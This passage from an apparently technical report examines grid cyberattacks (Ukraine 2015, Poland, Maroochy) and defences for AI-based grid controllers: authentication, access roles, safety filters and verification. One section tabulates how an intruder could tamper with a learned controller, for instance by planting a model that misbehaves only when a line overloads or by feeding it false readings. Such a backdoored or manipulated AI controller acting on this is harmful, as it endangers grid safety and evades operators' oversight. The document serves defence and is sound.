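A circuit breaker opens when it receives a valid command from the control system, whether or not an operator wanted it to open. In Ukraine in 2015, the intruders sent commands through the companies' own remote-access connections and control software, probably under the names of real employees. In Poland, they stopped the plant's controllers with a command that engineers also use, for instance during maintenance. They also installed corrupted software through the normal update function. Some of the devices could have checked it for the manufacturer's signature, but nobody had switched that check on.

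The error checks discussed earlier would not have prevented these attacks. When an intruder opens a breaker, the meter on that line correctly reads zero, which is consistent with the readings around it. State estimation would therefore have given an accurate picture of the grid as the intruders disconnected parts of it. A detector that watches for unusual behaviour might have raised an alarm, but in 2015 customers would already have been losing power.

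Stronger proof of identity at login would have made these intrusions harder. It would not have stopped someone whose access was genuine.

### People who already have access

Employees and contractors can do the same things without breaking in. In the best-known case, in 2000, Vitek Boden used a computer and radio equipment to send commands to sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Australia. He had worked for the company that installed the control system, and the local council had turned him down for a job. He no longer had permission to control anything, but he still had the knowledge and equipment from his former work. Engineers at first suspected faults in the new system. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks and waterways, and a court sentenced Boden to two years in prison.

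Staff at the smaller Polish plant made a similar mistake. The turbine stopped during maintenance, so the company blamed an error by the contractor's engineers and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks on the same day. In both cases, the first signs did not show whether the cause was a fault, a mistake by authorised staff or a deliberate attack.

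Authorised staff may also exceed their permissions with good intentions. An engineer might raise a power line's limit from 300 to 320 megawatts on a cold, windy evening. The change may be safe, because cold air and wind cool the line. But it becomes dangerous if the engineer had no authority to judge this, or if nobody lowers the limit when the weather warms. The recorded change looks the same in every case, so a reviewer needs to know the reason for it and when it should expire.

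### Manual operation and the cost of lost visibility

Manual operation restored power in Ukraine because it did not depend on the computers the intruders controlled. People at a substation could see the breakers and close them with local controls.

How fast this works depends on the number of crews. Suppose 50 substations each need a half-hour visit, including travel. Ten crews would finish in two and a half hours, but three would need eight and a half. A company that has cut its field staff because remote control works well would therefore recover more slowly when remote control fails.

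Restoring power is harder when the control room's screens don't work. Operators have to find out by telephone which breakers are open and how heavily the lines are loaded, and they cannot easily tell whether reconnecting one area will overload another. Staff must also keep operating substations by hand until they have replaced any damaged devices. This is one reason customers can have power again within hours while the company works under constraints for months.

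Nobody had to restore the Polish wind and solar farms by hand, because they could keep generating without instructions from the distribution company. They still posed a risk, because the company could not have lowered their output remotely if the grid had needed less wind power that day.

Recovery can also destroy evidence. Staff at the smaller Polish plant restored production faster by resetting the controllers, but this deleted the controllers' records. The intruders had also damaged the device they entered through. CERT Polska took more than three months to reconstruct the attack, partly from records that had survived a factory reset of a router at the wind farm.

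### How much skill the intrusions took

In 2015, patience seems to have mattered more than advanced tools. E-ISAC and SANS judged that the intruders' greatest strength was their ability to study three companies over a long period and then coordinate attacks on them. The intruders in Poland also prepared, exploring the smaller plant's network for about a week. But default passwords saved them much of the work at the wind and solar farms, and they automated part of the destruction. Their mistakes included failing to connect to some of the plant's motor drives, probably because they had not studied the drives well enough.

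The evidence that AI helped is weak. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote one function in the program that erased files at the manufacturing company, because the function's style differed from the rest of the code and its comments made no sense. The function overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but was slower than overwriting everything. This suggests that at least one intruder used AI to write code, but not that AI made the attack more effective. The intruders used a different program at the energy sites.

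### What the same access would permit with a learned controller

The published accounts of these three incidents mention no learned controller among the systems attacked. This is weak evidence that such controllers are safe, because few grids use them and a company might not disclose an attack on one. The rest of this section is therefore inference from what the intruders did to conventional systems.

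The line in the earlier example has a limit of 300 megawatts and a true flow of 308. A learned controller would normally move 20 megawatts of production from plant A to plant B, which would lower the flow to 298. An intruder with administrator access could interfere in several ways.

| Change | Possible result | What the control room might see |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: a retrained model that gives overloads almost no weight | The flow stays at 308 | An overload that the controller ignores |
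| Limit raised to 320 | The flow stays at 308 | Nothing unusual, if the alarm uses the same limit |
| Limit lowered to 250 | The controller moves 116 megawatts instead of 20 | Expensive but seemingly cautious decisions |
| Input changed from 308 to 284 | The controller does nothing | A normal flow, if the screens show the same false value |
| Model file replaced by one that acts wrongly only when this line is overloaded | Production moves from B to A and the flow rises to 318 | Normal behaviour until the first overload |
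| Controller switched off | The flow stays at 308 until a person or another program acts | A missing controller, if an alarm reports it |

Switching the controller off is the simplest of these changes and probably the easiest to notice. The harm would depend on whether operators still knew how to do the controller's work themselves. Raising a limit might take one entry on a screen. Replacing a model with one that fails only under chosen conditions would require a copy of the original, a good simulation of the grid and some skill in machine learning.

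An intruder who can already open breakers has little reason to tamper with the AI controller. In Ukraine, opening breakers cut power at once, whereas an altered model might do no harm for weeks. The controller becomes a more attractive target if it can command equipment the intruder cannot reach directly, or if the intruder wants the damage to continue and look accidental.

That second possibility deserves attention because staff at the smaller Polish plant mistook a sudden shutdown for a contractor's error. A learned controller's occasional poor switching decisions would be even easier to explain away, since operators expect such a model to make some mistakes.

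The incidents suggest that restoring the controller could also take longer than Tjhay and colleagues assume. The intruders spent more than six months inside the Ukrainian companies. At the larger Polish plant, CERT Polska found suspicious activity from as early as March 2025, although it could not confirm that the same group was behind all of it. In that time, a company could have copied an altered model into its routine backups and later restored the intruder's version. E-ISAC and SANS recommend keeping known good copies of control programs in protected storage, and the same advice would apply to model files, training data and limits.

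After the 2015 attack, CISA advised companies to prepare for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". For a learned controller, that means planning for it to keep running and give harmful commands without reporting a fault. Operators would need to be able to disconnect it without first proving that someone had tampered with it.

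## Proving who sent a measurement, a command or a change of settings

IEC 62351 is a family of standards that adds authentication to the communication protocols grids use. According to IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, its parts cover links between control centres and substations, fast messages inside a substation, user roles, the handling of keys and the logging of security events. Without such protection, any device on a substation's local network can copy, repeat or invent the messages that tell circuit breakers to open, as *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) points out. (GOOSE is the name of these messages.)

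Authentication cannot show whether an employee had a good reason to change a limit, so a company also needs rules about who may change what.

### Codes and signatures

A message authentication code is a number that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver has the same key and repeats the calculation. In a toy version, the code is the remainder after multiplying the message by the key and dividing by 97. Suppose the key is 37 and the control room sends plant A a setpoint of 480 megawatts. The product is 17,760, which leaves a remainder of 9, so the control room sends 480 with the code 9. If an intruder changes the setpoint to 500 on the way, the plant's controller calculates 70 instead of 9 and discards the message.

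Anyone who saw this toy message could work out the key. Real codes are much longer and use calculations that nobody knows how to reverse. In *Authentication of Smart Grid Communications using Quantum Key Distribution*, Alshowkan, Evans and colleagues (2021) used a 128-bit code, which a random guess would match about once in 340 trillion trillion trillion attempts.

A digital signature uses two keys instead of one. The sender reduces the message to a short fingerprint and combines it with a private key, which nobody else has, to produce the signature. The receiver uses the matching public key to check that the signature fits the message. The public key cannot create signatures, so the receiver cannot forge a message. In an investigation, the signature on a command shows which private key produced it, whereas a shared-key code could have come from anyone who held the key.

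Codes and signatures leave the message readable. Alshowkan and colleagues consider this an advantage in some grid applications, because staff can still read the data when looking for a fault.

### Old messages sent again

A valid code does not show when a message was sent. An intruder could record a genuine command to open a breaker and send it again a week later, and the code would still match. The sender therefore adds a counter to the message before calculating the code. If the breaker's controller has already accepted message 1,300, it rejects a repeat of message 1,041. The intruder cannot renumber the old message without the key, because the code would no longer match. The sender can instead add a timestamp, which lets the receiver reject anything older than, say, two seconds, but both then need correct clocks.

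*Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850* (Herath, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of codes and counter checks in a laboratory model of a substation at Virginia Tech.

| Interference | Code alone | Counter and timing checks alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old genuine message sent again | Missed | Stopped | Stopped |
| Forged message with a believable counter | Stopped | Missed | Stopped |
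| Flood of false messages | Stopped | Failed | Stopped |
| Genuine messages blocked | Missed | Noticed but not stopped | Noticed but not stopped |

The flood of false messages caused the counter checks to discard genuine ones. The authentication code prevented this because the device rejected the false messages before it checked their counters. Neither method could recover a blocked message, and the substation needs a second communication path for that.

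### Issuing and withdrawing keys

Codes and signatures are only as trustworthy as the keys used to make them. For signatures, a device usually creates its own pair of keys and sends the public one to a certificate authority, which the company runs or trusts. The authority checks the device's identity and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to that device. The IEC (2023) edition of the key management standard deals mainly with long-term keys like these.

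If someone steals a controller from a wind farm, the authority has to withdraw the controller's certificate. It can publish a list of withdrawn certificates or answer a query each time a device checks one; IEC provides for both. A substation that loses its link to the authority can't get the latest list or answer, so the company must decide beforehand whether devices there should keep accepting certificates they can't check.

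Fast substation messages go to many devices at once, and those devices share one group key. *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (Hussain, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes how a key distribution centre issues this key. Each device first proves its identity to the centre and gets its own long-term key, which the centre then uses to send it the group key securely. To exclude a device, the centre has to give all the others a new group key, because the excluded device still knows the old one.

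A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key methods that devices use today to prove their identity. Hussain and colleagues want to replace these methods now because grid equipment stays in service for so long. In their laboratory test, each step of a quantum-resistant alternative took about 0.1 milliseconds or less. Alshowkan and colleagues instead used single particles of light to establish shared keys between two sites 3.4 kilometres apart, over a utility's optical fibre in Chattanooga, Tennessee. They used the keys to authenticate messages between simulated energy devices on a network separate from the utility's operations.

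### What the checks cost in time

A message that reports a short circuit has to reach the breaker within 3 milliseconds, according to Herath and colleagues. *Caching-based Multicast Message Authentication in Time-critical Industrial Control Systems* (Tefek, Esiner and colleagues, 2023) gives a limit of 1 to 2 milliseconds for some protection messages, including all processing. The 2007 edition of the relevant part of the IEC 62351 standard recommended RSA signatures, but checking one took several milliseconds. Hussain and colleagues report that the 2020 edition therefore switched to HMAC and GMAC, two kinds of authentication code that use a shared key.

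All the times below come from laboratory tests on small or modest computers.

| Method | Time to create (milliseconds) | Time to check (milliseconds) | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA signature, 3,072-bit key | 70.0 | 8.4 | Alshowkan and colleagues |
| RSA signature, 2,048-bit key | 25.3 | 4.8 | Alshowkan and colleagues |
| Elliptic-curve signature | not given | 2.5 | Tefek and colleagues |
| GMAC code | 0.89 | 0.93 | Alshowkan and colleagues |
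| GMAC code | not given | 0.38 on average, 0.64 at most | Herath and colleagues |
| GMAC code | 0.005 | not given | Hussain and colleagues |
| HMAC code | not given | 0.004 | Tefek and colleagues |

The three GMAC results differ by a factor of almost 200, so a single published figure is little help in predicting how a particular device will perform. Much of the difference probably comes from the software. Alshowkan and colleagues wrote theirs in Python, a relatively slow language, while Hussain and colleagues used C. Still, codes were faster than RSA signatures in every test.

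Some measurements leave even less time, because instruments send them thousands of times a second. At 4,000 messages a second, one arrives every 0.25 milliseconds, so a device that needed 2.5 milliseconds to check each signature could not keep up. Hussain and colleagues tested eight standard message formats with a code that needs less computation than the two in the 2020 edition. Their small computer could prepare and send messages fast enough for seven of the formats. The eighth requires 96,000 messages a second, which leaves about 0.01 milliseconds for each, and the computer needed 0.07. Calculating the code took only 0.0005 milliseconds, so a faster code would not have solved the problem.

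Sharing one key among a group of devices is faster but less secure, because any device that holds the key can pretend to be any other device in the group. Separate keys for each receiver would prevent this, but the sender would have to calculate a separate code for each one. If each code took 0.004 milliseconds, codes for 100 receivers would take 0.4 milliseconds, longer than the 0.25 milliseconds between measurements.

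Tefek and colleagues propose preparing proofs in advance, which is possible because many urgent messages have only a few possible contents, such as "breaker open" or "breaker closed". The sender calculates a proof for each and sends the receivers a short summary of the proofs, authenticated with a key it has not yet revealed. It reveals the key later, with the message, when it is too late for a receiver to use the key to forge the summary. In the laboratory, the final check took microseconds. The method helps less with readings that are hard to predict.

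Most commands from a learned controller are less urgent. Creating and checking a 2,048-bit RSA signature took about 30 milliseconds, which hardly matters for a setpoint that changes every few seconds or switching advice that arrives every five minutes. Companies can therefore use signatures for setpoints, limits and model files, and keep shared-key codes for messages that can't wait for a signature.

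### Why much equipment still has no protection

CISA wrote in February 2026 that many operators still use old protocols without basic authentication, although secure versions have existed for "over two decades" (quoted by MeriTalk). This is a judgement about operational technology in general and doesn't measure how many substations are protected. CISA interviewed operators for the guidance and developed it with equipment manufacturers and standards bodies, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026).

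Old devices often cannot do the calculations that digital signatures require. Alshowkan and colleagues note that a field device's memory and processor are usually fixed when it is built, while signature keys have to grow longer over time to stay secure. The company must eventually replace the device. *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (2025) also points to the cost of key distribution centres and certificate authorities, which somebody has to run for as long as the equipment is in service.

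A cheaper option is to keep the old device unchanged and put a gateway in front of it to authenticate its traffic. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* warns that this leaves traffic between the device and the gateway unprotected. If the gateway is at the substation fence, an intruder inside the fence can change a reading before the gateway adds a valid authentication code to it.

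Operators also fear that security measures will interrupt service. For example, if a certificate expires, a substation may start rejecting genuine commands. The company could configure the equipment to raise an alarm and keep working, but an intruder might exploit that. A sensible compromise is to warn staff weeks before the certificate expires and let only essential functions continue afterwards.

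The standards are still changing too. In slides from March 2025 titled *IEC 62351*, Seewald (2025) presented a proposed new part of the standard that would encrypt the fastest substation messages on each network link and is meant to complement the existing codes.

### False data with a valid code

In the earlier example, the true flow on a line is 308 megawatts and an intruder wants the control room to see 284. If the intruder controls the meter itself, the meter calculates a valid code for 284. Only the error checks and detectors discussed earlier could then show that the number is wrong.

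The meter's code also protects a reading only until state estimation turns it into new numbers. The estimation software would have to sign its results to stop an intruder from altering them on their way to the learned controller.

A stolen login causes the same difficulty with commands. If an intruder logs in as an operator, the control system signs the intruder's commands as it would the operator's. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key, makes logging in this way harder, but it doesn't help if the intruder takes over a computer on which the operator has already logged in.

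Phasor measurement units can send false data even when nobody has touched them, because most set their clocks by GPS satellites. The civilian signal is open to the public, as *Real-Time Rejection and Mitigation of Time Synchronization Attacks* (2018) explains, so a receiver may accept a forged one. The unit then measures the voltage correctly but at the wrong moment. The resulting error in the angle is

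angle error in degrees = 360 × frequency × time error in seconds

On a 60-hertz grid, a timing error of one millisecond shifts the measured phase angle by 21.6 degrees. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on Phasor Measurement Units* (2021) cites a case in which a forged signal pushed the angle difference between two buses above 7 degrees. At that rate, a shift of 7 degrees takes a timing error of about a third of a millisecond.

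Such an error could undo a defence described earlier. In the three-bus grid, a phasor unit at bus 3 exposed two false meter readings because it reported an angle of −0.2 radians where they implied −0.3, a gap of about 5.7 degrees. A time error of about 0.27 milliseconds in the right direction would make the unit report −0.3 as well, so it would no longer contradict the false readings, even though its report would still be correctly signed.

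*Time Synchronization Attack in Smart Grid* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2012) found in simulations that false time can also disrupt line fault detection, voltage stability monitoring and the locating of disturbances. The best protection is a second clock that does not depend on satellites. False time also shifts every angle from the affected unit by the same amount (*On PMU Data Integrity under GPS Spoofing Attacks* (2020)), a pattern that software could in principle recognise if most other units were still correct.

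IEC reports that the 2023 key management standard also supports keys for the messages that carry the time between devices on a network. These keys protect the time messages within the substation, but not the satellite signal that the time may come from.

### Who may change a learned controller

Under role-based access control, each user gets a role that gives access only to what the job requires. The new edition of IEC's authorisation standard, published in July 2026, applies this to automated systems and software applications as well as to people (IEC, 2026), so a learned controller can have its own role.

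An invented grid company might divide the work as follows.

| Role | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Read measurements; send setpoints | Change limits or its own model |
| Control room operator | Overrule the controller or switch it off | Change limits permanently |
| Network engineer | Request a new limit; approve a colleague's request | Approve their own request |
| Model developer | Train a model and submit it for testing | Install it |
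| Model tester | Test and sign a model | Sign a model they trained |
| Security administrator | Assign roles, with a colleague's approval | Change limits or models |

The learned controller needs its own identity. If it logged in under an operator's name, nobody could tell from the records whether the operator or the controller had sent a command. The controller would also have all the operator's permissions, and so would an intruder who took it over.

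The administrator needs a colleague's approval to assign roles. Anyone who could assign them alone could bypass these controls, for instance by creating a second account and using it to approve requests from the first.

Approval by two people matters most for changes to the controller's limits and objectives. Changing a learned controller's objective usually means replacing its model file. One person therefore trains the new model, and another tests it and signs the file with a private key kept on an offline device. The controller's computer checks the signature each time it loads the model.

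A signature shows who approved the file and that it has not changed since, but it does not show that the model is safe. If someone tampered with the training data and the tests missed it, the tester would sign a harmful model in good faith. An intruder could also reinstall last year's model with a known weakness, because its signature remains valid, much as an intruder might repeat an old command. The signed file should include a version number, and the computer should reject an older version unless two people have approved the return to it.

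Companies need that exception for rollback, the return to an earlier model and its settings when a new one malfunctions. Staff should practise rollback, because an old model may not run with newer software or may not include a power line built since. Signatures also help if an intruder's altered model has been in the backups for months, because the file fails the check when staff try to restore it, unless the intruder also had the signing key.

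Records of these changes are useful only if nobody can rewrite them without being detected. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone alters entry 57, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 58. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every later entry, so the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a separate system that the log's administrators cannot change.

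### One request to raise a line limit

On a cold, windy evening, an engineer at the invented company wants to raise the limit on the line in the earlier example from 300 to 320 megawatts. The request goes through these steps.

1. The engineer logs in with a password and a physical security key, and requests 320 megawatts from 17:00 to 23:00. The request gives the expected temperature and wind.
2. A settings server confirms that the engineer's role allows such requests. It gives the request a number, and the engineer signs it.
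3. A second engineer logs in on another computer, checks the weather and the line's design data independently, and signs the same request.
4. The server confirms that two different people have signed, that the text is unchanged and that nobody has used the number before. It signs the new limit and sends it to the learned controller.
5. The controller checks the server's signature and starts to use 320. The control room's screens show the normal limit of 300 beside it.
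6. The log records the old and new values, both names and the reason.
7. At 22:30 the server warns the operators if the flow is still above 300, so that they have time to reduce it. At 23:00 it restores the old limit.

An outsider with one stolen password and a malicious engineer with genuine access would meet different obstacles.

| Control | Outsider with one stolen password | Malicious engineer |
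|---|---|---|
| Physical security key | Stops the login | No obstacle |
| Roles | Stop the request if the account belongs to someone in another job | No obstacle to requesting a limit |
| Second engineer | Stops the change if the password alone was enough to log in | Stops the change, unless the colleague is careless or an accomplice |
| Signed model file | Stops a replacement model | Stops a replacement model, unless the engineer also has the signing key |
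| Automatic expiry | Shortens the harm if all else fails | Shortens the harm if all else fails |
| Log | Helps investigators | Helps investigators and may deter |

Protection against a malicious engineer depends almost entirely on the second engineer, who must approve the request. If that colleague approves 30 routine requests a day, the thirty-first may get little attention. Requiring two approvals only where a mistake would be serious helps ensure that each request is properly checked. The malicious engineer could also give a false weather forecast as the reason for a change, so the second engineer needs a separate source.

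These controls also assume that nobody can bypass the server. An administrator who can edit the limit directly in the controller's memory, or switch off the signature check, needs no approval. The company would have to restrict that access as tightly as it restricts changes to the limits, and regularly compare the limit in use with the last one that two people signed.

### When approval takes too long

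Suppose a storm disconnects a neighbouring line at two in the morning, and the flow on this line rises to 310 megawatts. The operator has perhaps 15 minutes before the line overheats. The only engineer who could approve a higher limit is asleep and needs half an hour to log in.

Instead of raising the limit, the operator can often do better by moving production from plant A to plant B, or by switching off the learned controller and working by hand. Both actions are part of the operator's normal role and need no second signature. A company can reduce the problem by not requiring approval for such actions. But it shouldn't treat every cautious-looking change as harmless, because too low a limit makes the controller move production needlessly, as in the earlier example.

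If no other remedy is available, emergency access lets one person act alone within narrow bounds. The operator might be allowed to raise the line's limit to 315 megawatts for 30 minutes if an engineer has already calculated that the line can carry that much in cold weather. The system would alert a supervisor at once and restore the old limit after the 30 minutes, and someone outside the shift would review the case the next day. An intruder who gained this access would be bound by the same restrictions and would trigger the same alert.

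Emergency access also has to work when the login system has failed or when intruders have locked the operators out, as in Ukraine in 2015. A company can keep a few emergency passwords and security keys in a sealed envelope or safe, replace them after each use, and make sure crews can operate breakers at the substation without logging in to a central system. Emergency accounts attract intruders because they bypass the usual checks, so any use of one should set off an alarm.

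If staff need emergency access every week, the ordinary approval process is probably too slow, and people will start to share passwords or approve requests without reading them.

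## Operating limits enforced outside the AI model

An AI controller's command can carry a valid signature and still overload a power line if the controller acted on false readings or someone tampered with its model. A safety filter is separate software that checks each command against fixed limits before it reaches the equipment, and corrects or blocks any command that breaks them, regardless of the cause.

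### The smallest correction

A common design changes the command as little as possible. If a_AI is the list of changes that the controller proposes, the filter sends the list a that

minimises ‖a − a_AI‖² subject to the generator, ramp, voltage and line limits

Here ‖a − a_AI‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. A ramp limit restricts how fast a plant may change its output. A proposal that satisfies every limit passes unchanged.

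In an invented example, a learned controller proposes that a plant raise its output by 80 megawatts over the next five minutes. The plant's ramp limit is 5 megawatts a minute, which allows an increase of 25 megawatts. A nearby line carries 90 megawatts and has a limit of 100. Half of any increase flows over this line, so its 10 megawatts of room allow an increase of 20. The filter allows the lower of the two, an increase of 20 megawatts.

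With several plants, the filter has to divide the correction among them. Suppose the controller commands plants A and B to increase output by 20 megawatts each, and half of A's increase and a quarter of B's flow through the same line. The flow on that line would rise by 15 megawatts, but it has room for only 10. The smallest correction lowers A's increase to 12 megawatts and B's to 16, because A's output affects the line more. The two plants now produce 12 megawatts less than the controller commanded, and automatic generation control has to get that power elsewhere if the grid needs it.

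*Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou, 2025) applies this formula to batteries and flexible buildings on a local network. The owners of these devices do not know how the network is laid out, so the filter predicts voltages with a model trained on past measurements. The network company therefore does not have to share its data, but the filter can keep the voltage within limits only if the predictions are accurate.

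### What happens when the line reading is false

If an intruder changes the line reading in the first example from 90 to 70 megawatts, the filter calculates 30 megawatts of room on the line, enough for an increase of 60. The ramp limit still allows an increase of only 25, which brings the true flow to 102.5 megawatts.

| Line reading | Increase the line check allows | Increase the ramp limit allows | Increase passed | True flow afterwards |
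|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (true) | 20 | 25 | 20 | 100 |
| 70 (false) | 60 | 25 | 25 | 102.5 |
| 70 (false), no ramp limit | 60 | – | 60 | 120 |

The ramp limit needs no line reading and initially cuts the overload from 20 megawatts to 2.5, but it only slows the harm. If the intruder keeps subtracting 20 megawatts from the reading and the controller keeps requesting the rest of its 80, the filter will pass another 25 megawatts in the next five minutes and 10 in the five after that, bringing the true flow to 120. If the intruder instead holds the reading at 70, all 80 megawatts will pass within 20 minutes and the true flow will reach 130.

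The operator could therefore also cap the total change, for instance by requiring a person's approval before the plant moves more than 30 megawatts from its schedule. If nothing else on the grid changed, the true flow could then not exceed 105 megawatts, however long the false reading lasted.

The ramp limit and the cap still work because the filter compares the command with numbers it stores itself, such as the plant's schedule and the last setpoint it passed. To enforce the line limit, the filter has to rely on a meter. Other limits also differ in whether the filter can check them against stored numbers or needs a meter.

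| Limit | What the filter needs to check it | Can a false measurement loosen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest setpoint | The proposed setpoint | No |
| Ramp | The proposed setpoint and the last one passed | No |
| Switching actions per hour | A count of past commands | No |
| Line loading | The flow and the line's share of any change | Yes |
| Voltage | Measured or predicted voltages | Yes |
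| Frequency | The frequency and how fast it is changing | Yes |
| Battery charge | An estimate of the stored energy | Yes |

The filter's design can affect which limits a false reading could loosen. If the filter took the plant's present output from a meter instead of its own record, a false reading could loosen the ramp limit too.

Fixed limits have to suit both quiet periods and emergencies. A ramp limit stricter than the plant's physical one would hold back a controller responding correctly to the loss of another plant. Fixed limits also cannot detect a change in the wrong direction, so a tampered model could move the plant's output 25 megawatts the wrong way without breaking any of them. All limits, fixed or not, work only if nobody edits them without permission.

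### Margins and independent readings

A filter can allow for uncertain data by assuming the worst plausible case. For example, a line that has a 100-megawatt limit and carries half of any increase in power has room for an increase of 20 megawatts when its meter reads 90. If the meter may be wrong by 5 megawatts, the filter treats the reading as 95 and allows an increase of only 10. The line's share of the increase is also uncertain, and it changes when operators switch other lines. If the share could be as high as 60 percent, the filter should allow only 8.3 megawatts.

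Margins suit errors whose size engineers can bound, such as meter drift. A margin large enough to cover a falsification of 20 megawatts would leave a fifth of the line's capacity unused at all times, and an intruder could still defeat it by falsifying the reading by 30 megawatts. A margin is therefore practical only if other checks catch the larger falsifications.

Another option is to give the filter its own meter with a separate communication link. In the example, the controller's meter would show 70 megawatts and the filter's would show 90. If the filter uses the higher reading, it allows 20 megawatts as before, and the intruder has to falsify both readings to increase that amount.

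This rule creates a new weakness, because an intruder who made one meter read 120 could force the plant to cut its output for no reason. If the readings differ by more than the meters' normal error, the filter should raise an alarm and permit only small changes until staff find out which is right. Published tests of grid filters with their own sensors appear to be lacking, so the case for them rests on reasoning like this rather than measured results.

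### Penalties during training

Developers can also train a controller to stay within limits by subtracting a penalty from its reward whenever it breaks one. This discourages violations but doesn't prevent them. Suppose a risky action earns 5 points more than a safe one but overloads a line once in 100 uses. If the penalty is 200 points, it averages only 2 points per use, so the controller learns to choose the risky action. A penalty of 1,000 would lead it to choose the safe one, but only in situations that resemble those in training.

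Constrained training adjusts the penalty automatically. The program maximises

expected reward − λ × (expected violations − permitted violations)

where λ is the size of the penalty. It rises while there are more violations than permitted and falls when there are fewer. This still controls an average over many runs and does not check any single command.

Chen and colleagues, whose 2021 tests of learned controllers were described in an earlier section, point out that a controller that causes blackouts in training only receives a penalty. They warn that in real use, violations of operating limits "can not be provably avoided". In their simulation of a six-bus grid, false inputs led a trained controller to charge a battery at peak demand, and a line was overloaded for more than eight hours out of 24. A filter with a true reading of that line could have stopped the charging.

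*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of constrained training for grid switching. It consists of 39 ordinary and 64 constrained tasks, designed with grid operators and run in the Grid2Op simulator. Half of the constrained tasks forbid any loss of supply to customers and any splitting of the grid into separate parts. The other half limit how often lines become overloaded or disconnect because of an overload.

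Marchesini and colleagues tried one constrained training method on the smallest grid, with 14 buses. The controller failed to run the grid effectively and still often exceeded the permitted number of violations. It also overloaded lines more severely than controllers trained without constraints, perhaps because the constraints made the task too hard to learn. The test covered only one method on one grid, but it shows that adding a constraint to the training does not ensure that the controller will obey it.

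Simple rules written by people helped much more. One rule keeps the controller idle while every line is below 95 percent of its limit. Another also returns the grid to its normal connections step by step during these periods. The table shows what share of a simulated month the grid kept running under a controller trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

| Simulated grid | No rule | Idle rule | Idle rule and return to normal connections |
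|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, random line losses | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, random line losses and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The rules also applied during training, so part of the gain probably came from an easier learning task. On the larger grids, even the best version lasted less than nine days. The idle rule relies on line readings, so an intruder who made an overloaded line read 90 percent could keep the controller from acting.

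People can also correct a controller's unsafe actions while it trains. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) combines such corrections with an adjustable penalty, and reports better voltage control in simulation than standard methods. The controller is meant to learn safer behaviour instead of relying only on corrections during use. A controller trained this way might need a filter less often, but the operator would still need one for situations the training missed.

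### Proving what a neural network can do

Formal verification calculates the worst output a neural network can produce for any input within a stated range, while ordinary testing tries only a sample of inputs. If a controller responded correctly to every line reading except those between 97.2 and 97.4 megawatts, tests at whole megawatts would miss the fault, but an intruder who searched for weaknesses might find it.

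Many neural networks consist of units that are either off, outputting zero when their input is negative, or on, passing a positive input through unchanged. For each pattern of off and on units, the network reduces to a linear formula whose worst output is easy to calculate. But a network with 30 units can have about a billion patterns. Verification software represents each unit's state as a 0-or-1 variable and uses an optimisation program that can rule out many patterns at once. *Closing the Loop* (2022) explains that this search covers the entire permitted range of inputs and so gives an exact worst case.

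Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, introduced what they believed was the first method for verifying neural networks in power systems. They tested it on networks that classify grid states as safe or unsafe, using model grids with 9, 14 and 162 buses. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, then verified networks that calculate how much each plant should produce, on grids of up to 300 buses. The worst violations they could not rule out were up to ten times as large as those that conventional methods had found. These worst cases lay at the edges of the training range, and training the networks on a wider range than the one in use reduced the violations. Developers should therefore train a controller on conditions more extreme than those they expect.

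Exact verification is slow. Earlier work that used the full alternating-current equations needed up to five hours even for small grids, according to *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023). *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes exact methods as mostly limited to moderately sized networks and linear constraints, and proposes reducing the worst case during training instead. In *Closing the Loop*, the model of a planned North Sea wind power hub was too complex for a guarantee that covered every case.

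A proof also covers false readings, provided they fall within the stated range. For example, it could show that no combination of readings in that range makes the controller command more than 60 megawatts. It could not show that a 60-megawatt command suits the true state of the grid, because the controller receives only the readings. The proof also applies to only one version of the model, so it no longer holds if someone retrains or replaces the model. A filter outside the model still limits the new version's commands.

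### Filters tested in simulation

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) used the Grid2Op simulator to test a filter that simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed its limit. In the hardest test, a line on the 14-bus grid failed at the start of each run. A run could last at most 200 steps, or about 17 simulated hours.

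| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions rejected per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned controller with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned controller with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The filter tripled the learned controller's survival, but the most heavily loaded line still went 14 percent over its limit on average, probably because the filter replaced each rejected action with no action, which does not relieve a line that the failure has already overloaded. The two-level controller, which chooses from a small set of simple switching actions, did best and rarely needed correction. On a grid with 118 buses, however, a learned controller without a filter also survived every step, with a peak loading of 0.88 compared with 0.87 for the two-level controller with a filter.

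These figures are weak evidence. Malik's paper still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures. It also describes the filter inconsistently, in one place as choosing the nearest safe action and in another as taking no action. The tests also gave the filter accurate data. If the estimate of the grid's state were false, the filter would simulate the grid in the wrong state and could approve a harmful action.

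A control barrier function is a different kind of filter, which slows a quantity down as it approaches its limit. If h is the distance to the limit, the filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h
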